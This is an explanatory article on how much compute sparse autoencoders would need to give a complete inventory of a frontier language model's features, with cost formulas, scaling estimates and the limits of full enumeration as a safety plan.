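# The compute cost of sparse autoencoders for frontier models, and what it means for full understanding as a safety plan

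## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does the cost argument say?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into simpler units, many of which people can interpret. For example, one unit may respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to bugs in computer code. In 2023 and 2024, SAEs became a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually yield a complete inventory of what a model represents, which developers could check for danger. The cost argument against this hope is that a complete inventory of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) would take more computing than any developer would pay for.

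### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The vector being updated is called the residual stream. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of units called neurons, known as the multilayer perceptron (MLP), does further processing. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. By the middle of the stack, the vector for a token such as "Bridge" reflects the words before it as well as the word itself.

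The obvious way to read activations, one neuron at a time, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text, so seeing it fire tells a person very little about what the model is processing.

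The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) sets out in detail. On this view, a feature is a concept or property that the model represents as a direction in its activations. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. A model can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them occur at once. The drawback is interference, because each active feature looks slightly like several others.

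Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The evidence for superposition in real language models is more indirect. For instance, large models contain information about little-known people, and there are presumably more such people than the models have neurons.

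### How the autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, every activation vector is the sum of a few feature directions from a very large set, and the task is to recover that set from examples. The problem has many more unknowns than equations, but sparsity makes it solvable in principle, because few combinations of features fit a vector when only a handful can be active at once. Solving it exactly is still intractable at scale, so Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE, an approximation that takes little enough compute to handle billions of examples. They also worried that stronger methods might find features that the model itself cannot use.

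An SAE takes a vector *x* of *d* numbers and has *n* units of its own, called latents. The full set of latents is its dictionary, and *n* is the dictionary's width. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder computes how active each latent is:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

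Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a table of *n* rows and *d* columns, one row per latent, the two *b* terms are learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the latents that remain:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

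$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is the total activity of all the latents, weighted by a constant λ, and it pushes most latents to zero on any given token. This penalty also makes the SAE systematically understate how active the latents should be. For example, if a single latent *z* has to reproduce the number 2 under the loss (2 − *z*)² + *z*, the loss is lowest at *z* = 1.5. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by replacing the penalty with a rule they call TopK, which keeps the *k* most active latents and sets the others to zero.

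Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied an SAE to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. In one of their examples, the model reads "The Golden Gate Bridge", and the researchers take the residual-stream vector at "Bridge" from the middle layer. The encoder compares this vector with the row for each latent in the dictionary, about 34 million in the widest version. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents are active and the rest are zero.

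For "Bridge", the most active latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The next four represent the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activity and adds up the results. The sum resembles the original vector but doesn't match it exactly. Across many tokens, the SAEs in this study explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

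The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, but it doesn't measure whether those parts match the model's own features. The early evidence that they might came from artificial data. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published in December 2022, describes training SAEs on vectors that researchers at the AI safety company made by mixing feature directions they had chosen. The SAEs recovered the directions almost completely, even with dictionaries up to eight times wider than necessary. In a real language model, the features aren't known in advance, so researchers can't directly determine how wide the dictionary should be.

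### The plan to list every feature

Ordinary testing shows how a model behaves on the inputs that testers try. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) contrasted machine learning's usual concern, average performance over a known range of data, with safety claims such as "a model will never lie", which cover every input, including ones unlike anything in training. No test suite can include all possible inputs. A model may have many features, but their number is finite, and Olah suggested that researchers with a complete set might enumerate those instead of inputs.

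Elhage and colleagues had sketched the idea the year before. They wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features", so that researchers could make statements about every basic unit of the network's computation and catch problems that no one had thought to look for. Researchers would first list every feature and work out what each one stands for. They would then find the features that relate to deception, manipulation or other dangers, and show that none of them causes dangerous behaviour.

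The last step is harder than it sounds because a capable model will have features for deception, if only to represent a world in which people deceive each other. Finding such a feature therefore proves little. Elhage and colleagues proposed a subtler kind of claim, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are chains of connected features that carry out a computation. This claim requires a complete list of features, because a deception feature missing from the list could take part in one of those circuits.

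Templeton and colleagues also hoped in 2024 that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety" and reveal whether a model that appears safe in training will stay safe once people use it. Two findings encouraged them. Their SAEs had been trained only on text, yet some latents also responded to matching images. Some latents also responded both to general discussion of a danger and to concrete cases of it, such as insecure code. They did not say that this use would require every feature, so their aim was less demanding than the one from 2022. Olah, of Anthropic, called the enumeration idea vague and highly speculative, and thought there was a significant chance it wouldn't work.

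### The cost argument

Against the plan in its strict form, the argument runs as follows:

1. To rule out dangerous behaviour by going through a model's features, a developer needs a list of nearly all of them.
2. A frontier model has vastly more features than today's largest dictionaries have latents.
3. The compute needed to train a dictionary rises at least in proportion to its width.
4. Training dictionaries wide enough to cover everything would therefore cost more than a developer would spend, and possibly more than training the model did.

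So the plan is unrealistic unless someone finds a much cheaper method.

The encoder formula shows the reason for premise 3. For every token in the training data, a standard SAE compares the vector with all *n* rows, so doubling the width doubles the arithmetic even if the amount of data stays the same. Premise 4 is less secure, because "vastly more" and "in proportion" are too vague to give a total. Calculating the total requires figures for the compute needed to train one dictionary, the width that full coverage would need, and the number of places in the model that need their own dictionary.

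People also confuse this argument with two related claims. One is that SAEs take a lot of compute, which could be true even if there were enough compute for complete coverage. The other is that SAEs are not useful, which doesn't follow from the argument, since a dictionary missing most features might still reveal something worth knowing.

### Where the argument came from

The researchers developing the method raised this objection almost from the start. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues warned that separating out the features of a large model would be a "massive" computation. Researchers would have to break down a table of activations, with millions of neurons along one side and billions of tokens along the other, into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. At the time, Elhage and colleagues described this as an engineering challenge of a kind that AI laboratories were not set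 up to handle.

Three months later, the Conjecture report described weak signs of more than 100,000 features in a small language model with a 256-number residual stream. If the ratio of features to residual stream size held or grew, the report said, the method would be very costly for the largest models, "possibly more costly than training the models themselves". The report added that the work might never help with frontier systems, especially if developers wanted to inspect a model repeatedly during training. A co-author later regretted publishing the 100,000 figure, because readers had given it too much weight, and strongly suspected that the SAEs behind it had not trained for long enough.

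The doubt soon reached alignment research forums. On 30 April 2023, a short follow-up post, *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, presented results from a tiny model and expressed hope of moving to larger ones. A commenter wrote that the method might not be computationally feasible for state-of-the-art models, but that a full set of features may be unnecessary if training recovers the most important ones first. The slides attached to the post, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's *Minor sparse coding update*, listed "Evaluate feasibility for future models" among the next steps.

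The Conjecture report had suggested that if SAEs needed too much compute, researchers could instead build models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues had tried this and given it up by October 2023. Even when they forced a model to use one neuron at a time, which leaves no room for superposition, its neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explained why with a small calculation. Suppose four equally common features each indicate a different next token, and a single on-off neuron helps predict that token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two unrelated features, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features. That left decomposing finished models as the main way to get a full list of features, which made the compute required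 matter more.

The two best-known statements about how much compute SAEs require date from 2024. In May, under the heading "Getting All the Features and Compute", Templeton and colleagues wrote that they were far from finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, quite likely by orders of magnitude, even in the one layer they studied. They judged that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. They called this untenable and concluded that "we must find significantly more efficient algorithms". One direction they had in mind was to reduce the compute needed to run SAEs, for example with a mixture of experts, a design in which only a fraction of the network runs on any given token. The other was to learn rare features from less data.

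OpenAI followed in June 2024 with its own SAE work on GPT-4, announced in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*. In its list of limitations, the company wrote that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might require "billions or trillions of features", which would be challenging even with its improved techniques. In the accompanying paper, Gao and colleagues also suggested that mixtures of experts could reduce the compute needed for much larger SAEs.

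Critics now cite these passages as admissions, and in a sense they are. But both laboratories were describing the limits of work they had just published and meant to continue, and both suggested more efficient methods as the remedy. The two statements also differ, though neither includes a calculation. Anthropic compared the compute required with that used to train the model, but said it had no estimate of how many features there were. OpenAI gave a range for the number of features, with the top a thousand times the bottom, but did not compare the compute required with anything.

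## How much does one dictionary cost, and how does the bill grow with width?

Training one large dictionary on one layer probably takes a very small fraction of the compute used to train the model itself. But the compute grows faster than the dictionary's width, because wider dictionaries also need more data, and covering the whole model requires repeating the training for every layer.

### The cost formula

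Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Comparing a vector of *d* numbers with one row of the encoder takes about *d* multiplications and *d* additions, so comparing it with all *n* rows takes about 2*nd* FLOP. The decoder takes the same amount. Calculating how every number in the SAE should change during training takes about 4*nd* FLOP for the encoder and 4*nd* for the decoder. The total is about 12*nd* FLOP per token.

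Most of that arithmetic involves zeros. If only *k* latents are active, the decoder needs only *k* of its *n* columns, and the corrections apply only to those *k* latents. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the rest. The one large step they couldn't shrink was the encoder's forward pass, because finding the *k* highest-scoring latents requires scoring all *n*. That leaves about 2*nd* FLOP per token, which reduces compute by up to a factor of six.

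Someone also has to run the language model to produce the activations. As a rule of thumb, this takes two FLOP per token for each parameter (learned number) that the model uses, or 2*P* for a model that uses *P* of them. One run supplies activations for every layer, so the bill for *T* tokens and *L* layers, with one dictionary per layer, is roughly:

$$C \approx T\,(L\,c\,n\,d + 2P)$$

Here *c* is 12 if every operation is dense and 2 if only the encoder's forward pass is.

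Storing activations adds to the cost. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. Storing 8 billion tokens of activations from one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 tebibytes of disk. Keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was still typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model over the text again.

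We can apply the formula to OpenAI's largest 2024 dictionary, which had 16.8 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. The size of GPT-4's residual stream isn't public, so we use *d* = 10,000 as an illustration. With sparse operations, training would take 2 × 16.8 million × 10,000 FLOP per token, for a total of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. With dense operations, the total would be about 8 × 10²² FLOP.

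OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute either, but outside estimates are on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP. On those numbers, training the dictionary took around a thousandth as much compute as training the model. An SAE of this size would have about 336 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GPT-3. It still took far less compute than GPT-4, mainly because it trained on 40 billion tokens, while frontier models train on trillions.

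Producing the activations may well have taken more compute than training the SAE. OpenAI took them from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. If GPT-4 uses more than about 200 billion parameters per token, running it that far took more arithmetic than training the SAE.

### The largest runs of 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They didn't publish the model's size or the number of training tokens, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how many FLOPs these runs took. They reported that 2% of latents in the narrowest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens.

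Dead latents waste compute because the encoder still calculates a score for each of them on every token. The widest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only a little over four times as many live ones, about 12 million. By the end of training, nearly two-thirds of its encoder's compute was spent on dead latents.

OpenAI largely fixed this. When Gao and colleagues took no precautions, they saw up to 90% of latents die. They made two changes:

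- They started each latent's encoder row pointing in the same direction as its decoder column.
- They added a second loss term, which trains dead latents to rebuild whatever the live ones have missed. This adds about 10% to the compute.

Only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's 16.8-million-latent dictionary were dead, which leaves about 15.6 million alive. That is more live latents than Anthropic's dictionary had, although OpenAI's was half as wide.

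Gao and colleagues trained their smaller dictionaries until the error stopped improving, but they couldn't do the same for the largest one "because of compute constraints". The illustrative 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is therefore the compute for a partly trained dictionary.

### Why the bill grows faster than the width

The compute needed per token rises in proportion to the dictionary's width, *n*. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence also rises with width, roughly as *n*^0.65 for GPT-4 and *n*^0.6 for the much smaller GPT-2. Multiplying the two, the total compute needed to train a dictionary for GPT-4 grows as about *n*^1.65. The GPT-4 exponent is rough because the individual fits behind it were noisy.

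Gao and colleagues also warned that this trend "must break at some point". If each token activates *k* latents, the average latent gets *kT*/*n* training examples over the whole run. When *T* grows only as *n*^0.65, a dictionary ten times wider gives each latent fewer than half as many examples, and the number approaches zero as the dictionary widens. If a latent needs some minimum number of examples, *T* must eventually grow in proportion to *n*, and training compute in proportion to *n*².

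| How training tokens grow | How SAE compute grows | 10 times wider | 100 times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | *n* | 10 times | 100 times |
| As *n*^0.65 | *n*^1.65 | about 45 times | about 2,000 times |
| In proportion to *n* | *n*² | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the mix of width and training steps that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, rather than training to convergence. As compute increased, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so with the best mix it grows a little more slowly than the square of the width, *n*². They cautioned that the trend might change with larger compute budgets.

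Gao and colleagues doubted this way of choosing a budget. More latents make a low reconstruction error easier to reach, so the error isn't a fair way to compare dictionaries of different widths, and researchers train SAEs to get the latents. They thought the ideal amount of training was between the compute-optimal point and full convergence. An exponent between 1.65 and 2 is therefore reasonable for a rough budget, with more reason to use the upper end for dictionaries far wider than any that exist.

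The extra width also buys less and less. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries at convergence. With 32 active latents per token, it reduces to roughly:

$$\text{error} \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Making the dictionary ten times wider shrinks the first term by about 31%, but takes about 45 times the compute. The second term is an error floor that doesn't shrink with width, though allowing more active latents lowers it slightly and makes added width more effective. Gao and colleagues weren't sure why this floor exists. One possibility they raised is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can't represent efficiently.

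Dictionaries for larger language models take more compute to train. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries widened. Larger models also usually have a larger *d*, so each latent takes more compute.

### Dictionaries for every layer

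The two 2024 laboratory papers each studied a single layer of a large model. Gemma Scope instead has more than 400 dictionaries, covering every layer of two small models and a few layers of a third. By the formula, one of its 131,000-latent dictionaries for the 9-billion-parameter model takes only about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with dense operations. But the suite has dictionaries of that width at three locations in each of 42 layers, each in several versions with different sparsity levels. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs, counting all the versions.

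In total, the suite used about 20 pebibytes of disk and over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3. GPT-3 took around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the suite took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, several times the illustrative figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary. The main release contains a little over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. Much of the compute in a project like this goes to training many modest dictionaries at different locations and settings.

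Anthropic has since published cost estimates for a related method. A transcoder is like an SAE, except that it learns to predict what an MLP block will output instead of rebuilding its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, estimated what it would take to train one on each of two Gemma 2 models:

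| Model | Latents, all layers | Training tokens | FLOP | Hours on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

Because each latent writes to many layers, the decoder has about *L*/2 times as many parameters as the encoder. The dense cost becomes 6*nd*(1 + *L*/2) FLOP per token, where *n* now counts the latents in all layers. For the two runs, this gives about 3.9 × 10²⁰ and 7.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, very close to Anthropic's estimates. The larger run would take about 20 days on a server with eight H100s, which a well-funded research group could afford but many academics could not.

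Ameisen and colleagues had not written sparse code like OpenAI's, but they thought it could cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to *L*/2, because decoders make up so much of a cross-layer transcoder. Even without it, their cross-layer transcoders did at least as well as separate transcoders for each layer with the same training compute, because they needed far fewer latents in total. They also increased the number of training steps slightly more slowly than the number of latents, a choice they described as a rough best guess.

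Cost figures for newer suites are scarce. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite that Alibaba trained on its Qwen3 models. The millions of features are spread over many dictionaries, none wider than about 65,000 latents. The team used 14 GPUs and trained each dictionary on 5 to 9 billion tokens, but the paper gives no total for compute. It also compares open suites, including Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models, and lists their layers and widths without costs.

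Evaluating dictionaries also takes compute. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), collects published figures for both training and evaluation. One standard set of eight tests takes almost two hours per dictionary on a consumer graphics card, even with just 16,000 latents. An audit of that benchmark used roughly 500 to 650 H100-hours for evaluation and only about 84 for training dictionaries.

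### Ways to cut the cost

#### Scoring fewer latents

With sparse code, almost all of the SAE's remaining compute goes to the encoder's scoring of latents. A mixture of experts reduces this by dividing the dictionary into *E* groups and using a small router to pick one group for each vector. The encoder's compute falls from 2*nd* to about 2*nd*/*E*, plus 2*Ed* for the router. With 64 groups, the encoder would score about 262,000 of a dictionary's 16.8 million latents per token.

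If each group stays the same size as the dictionary grows, only the router's compute per token grows, and much more slowly than a full encoder's would. Total compute would then grow not much faster than the number of training tokens, at least until the router itself became large. Gao and colleagues only proposed the idea, but Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers have since worked on such designs. However, if the router sends vectors containing the same feature to different groups, each group needs its own latent for that feature, and the duplicates take up some of the dictionary's width.

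#### Using less precise numbers

Lower precision leaves the FLOP count alone but makes each operation faster and each number smaller. At the interpretability company Goodfire, chanind-goodfire, in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post that gives only this account name as its author, tested eleven combinations of precision on small language models. For a dictionary of 262,144 latents, storing the weights in 16 bits and the optimizer's state in 8 bits took 45% of the memory and ran 1.41 times as fast as full precision. (The optimizer's state is the set of running averages that training uses to decide how far to move each weight.)

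Storing the optimizer state in 8 bits made no detectable difference on a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks. But chanind-goodfire also measured the error on tokens at the start of a sequence, which the SAEs hadn't seen in training and where activations are unusually large. On these tokens, the error was about 23 times as high with 8-bit optimizer state as with full precision. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that tiny updates aren't always lost, reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level and added 1.6% to the time per step.

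On another class of unfamiliar tokens, with smaller activations than usual, every recipe did about as well as full precision. So the failure came from the size of the activations, and it doesn't show that low precision loses rare concepts in general. It does show that an SAE can score well on average and still be badly wrong on a small class of inputs, so an average score is not enough to evaluate an SAE meant to rule out rare dangers.

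chanind-goodfire fitted a dictionary of just over a million latents on a single H100, alongside the 2-billion-parameter model whose activations it was trained on, by using low precision and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. The test lasted only 200 steps, which was enough to show that training runs but too short to show whether the dictionary is any good. At 0.78 seconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, training on a billion tokens would take a little over two days, and training on the 40 billion that OpenAI used would take nearly three months.

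#### Reusing activations

The other large use of compute is running the language model. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested whether an SAE needs fresh activations throughout training or can repeatedly reuse a smaller stored set. They trained 96 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, varying the width, the total training and the number of unique activations. Quality rose quickly as the stored set grew, then levelled off. Storing only enough activations to reach that plateau cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

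The saving in compute is smaller, because the SAE still has to process every token on every pass. Suppose running the model takes as much compute per token as training the SAE. Storing an eighth of the activations and going over them eight times would then cut total compute by a factor of about 1.8, and more reuse could not raise that factor above 2. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times.

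Reusing activations may also help least with the largest dictionaries, which need the most compute. In the study's longest runs, the stored set had to grow roughly in proportion to the dictionary, from at least 20 million activations for 16,000 latents to at least 160 million for 128,000, or around 1,200 per latent. If the same ratio held at 16.8 million latents, far beyond the sizes tested, the SAE would need about 20 billion unique activations. Reuse would then only halve the number of activations to generate for a run of 40 billion tokens.

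An SAE also can't learn a feature from repeated passes over data that doesn't contain it. If tokens were independent, a feature that occurs with probability *p* would be missing from a set of *U* activations with probability (1 − *p*)^*U*, so a feature that appears once in 100 million tokens would be missing from a set of 20 million about 82% of the time. Koriagin and colleagues chose their set sizes by average reconstruction, which would barely change if such a feature were missing.

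## How many latents would complete coverage need, and would that cost more than training the model?

Nobody has counted the features in a large language model, so we can only guess how many latents complete coverage would need. The developers' guesses start at about a billion. With a billion latents in every layer, training the dictionaries for a model like GPT-4 would take on the order of a hundred times as much compute as training the model itself. That estimate could be far too high or too low, because it depends mostly on the number of latents, and there may be no definite number of features to cover.

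### Which concepts get their own latent

Templeton and colleagues measured coverage by searching for latents that matched particular concepts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token, and had the model explain what each responds to. A person then judged whether any explanation picked out the concept. An explanation that mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists would have failed, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would have barely passed.

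Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and list dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. Even that dictionary therefore lacked dedicated latents for some of the information the model could recall.

To find out which concepts were missing, they tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They chose concepts with one-word names and estimated how common each was by searching for the word in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The search was crude and counted the verb "lead" as the metal, for example. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't, and the frequency cut-off was similar in all four categories.

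The cut-off depended on the number of alive latents, which was about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million in the three dictionaries. In each, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent once its frequency reached slightly less than one over the number of alive latents. For the widest dictionary, that is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided.

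This pattern suggests that a dictionary should need about a billion alive latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues speculated that the pattern reflects Zipf's law, by which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as common as the first. If SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, a dictionary twice as wide would reach concepts about half as common.

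The estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since a billion is over 80 times the largest number of alive latents tested. It also gives only slightly better than even odds that the concept will have a latent, so near-complete coverage at that frequency would take more latents. The SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's own, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the effect of a concept's frequency in the SAE's data from that of its frequency in Sonnet's. If the SAE's data is what matters, researchers could find a rare concept by adding text about it, without adding latents.

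### Guesses at the total

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model", and that bigger models are more complicated. Amodei counted more than 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that figure includes the dead latents. OpenAI's range of billions or trillions also starts at about a billion.

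By the frequency rule, a billion latents would roughly cover concepts that appear once in a billion tokens, and a trillion would cover those that appear once in a trillion. If a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, a concept at the first frequency would occur 10,000 times in training, and one at the second would occur ten times. Whether complete coverage needs a billion or a trillion latents therefore depends partly on how often a concept must appear in training before the model forms a feature for it.

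Lower estimates came from readers of *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post. One assumed that Sonnet resembles a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with a residual stream of about 8,200 numbers. Some research suggests that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of that number, which gives about 67 million features. Another reader assumed that such a model memorises 6 billion bits of information and that each feature takes 12 bits, which gives 500 million features. Both doubted that SAEs would work at such widths.

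None of these figures comes from counting features, and the highest is about 15,000 times the lowest. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they didn't know how to tell whether they had found every feature, "if that's even the right frame".

### The bill for a billion latents

The illustrative run for OpenAI's 16.8-million-latent dictionary took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP with sparse operations and used 40 billion tokens. A dictionary with a billion latents would be about 60 times as large. If compute grows as *n*^1.65, where *n* is the number of latents, training that dictionary for one layer would take about 850 times as much compute (1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and 570 billion tokens. If compute grows as *n*², it would take about 3,550 times as much compute (4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and 2.4 trillion tokens.

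The table extends the same calculation to other widths and to a model with 100 layers, again using 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training compute. Each range runs from the lower exponent to the higher one.

| Latents per layer | FLOP for one layer | FLOP for 100 layers | Multiple of GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.13 |
| 67 million | 1.3–2.1 × 10²³ | 1.3–2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3–2.1 |
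| 500 million | 3.6 × 10²⁴ – 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ – 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 36–120 |
| 1 billion | 1.1–4.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1–4.8 × 10²⁷ | 110–480 |
| 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10³⁰ – 4.8 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10³² – 4.8 × 10³³ | 10 million – 480 million |

Training the dictionaries would take as much compute as training GPT-4 at about 46 to 57 million latents per layer, roughly three times the width OpenAI reached in 2024. So Anthropic's judgement that full coverage would take more compute than training the model holds for the readers' lower estimate as well as for a billion features, provided that each layer needs its own dictionary of the estimated size.

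Newer models take much more compute to train, though their developers rarely publish how much. If one took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training 100 dictionaries of a billion latents each would take about 2 to 10 times that. This estimate keeps the dictionary size used for GPT-4, but larger models need larger dictionaries, so it understates the compute needed.

The compute estimate depends most on the target width. Going from a billion latents to a trillion multiplies the required compute by at least 89,000, while the choice of exponent changes the estimate for a billion latents only about fourfold.

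The number of layers that need a dictionary could change the answer by a factor of 100 or more. Neighbouring layers probably share many features, because the residual stream carries information forward. Researchers might therefore train a dictionary for only every tenth layer, which would cut the compute by a factor of ten but miss any feature that appears and disappears between those layers.

Amodei and OpenAI were also estimating totals for a whole model. If a billion features were spread evenly over 100 layers without overlap, each layer would need only 10 million latents, and training the whole set would take about 5% of GPT-4's training compute. The borough result makes an even split unlikely, since 12 million alive latents in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet still left many gaps.

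Better training methods could, in theory, save even more compute. Suppose a mixture of experts divides a billion latents into groups of 262,000 and sends each vector to one group. The encoder's compute then falls by a factor of about 3,800, and the total for 100 layers drops below GPT-4's training compute.

However, one vector may contain features for a bridge, the French language and a sarcastic tone, and a single group would need to hold all three. Sending each vector to 32 groups would bring the total back to between one and four times GPT-4's training compute. Routing also doesn't reduce storage, since each billion-latent dictionary would still have 20 trillion parameters.

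### Splitting and combining

A wider dictionary adds some new concepts and also divides old ones into more specific latents. In the narrowest of Anthropic's three dictionaries, one latent represented San Francisco. The middle one had two latents in its place, and the widest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. The same part of the two wider dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the narrowest.

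Recent work on images suggests that splitting is not just an accident of training that researchers could undo by merging the fragments before counting them. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for learning dictionaries that vary less between training runs. In a narrow dictionary learned this way, one latent represented golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as wide, six latents covered details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Two standard kinds of SAE kept a nearly identical retriever latent at both widths. Most of the new method's latents reappear across runs, so the finer divisions probably reflect something in the model, but nothing indicates how fine they should get.

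A coarse latent may be enough for many purposes. A developer who wants to know whether a model is representing San Francisco doesn't need eleven separate latents for it. If so, counting every possible subdivision overestimates the width required.

Complete coverage needs fewer latents still, because latents can represent concepts in combination. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a concept with no latent of its own can still be present in the reconstructed activations. For example, a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, a thousand latents for places and a thousand for types of event could describe a million combinations of place and event type. The borough test checked for latents whose explanations named the borough, so it would have missed any borough that several broader latents expressed together.

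How much this helps depends on how the model represents New York City. If it adds two broader features, a list of those two is already complete. If it has a separate direction for the city, the list is missing a feature, even though the combination identifies the right place. The coverage experiment can't distinguish these cases. In either case, someone searching the dictionary one latent at a time would not find New York City.

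### Limits that more width may not remove

Other findings suggest that even a billion latents might fall short. Some features may be continuous, like the hues around a colour wheel, forming what researchers call a feature manifold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into smaller and smaller arcs. An SAE might therefore lower its loss by using many latents on a common manifold while rare features get none.

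They worked out when this would happen by treating training as a choice of where to put *N* latents. Suppose the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a manifold with *m* latents is proportional to $m^{-\beta}$. One more latent on the most common manifold then reduces the loss in proportion to $m^{-(1+\beta)}$. A first latent for feature *i* reduces it in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation, the two gains are about equal:

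$$m \propto i^{(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

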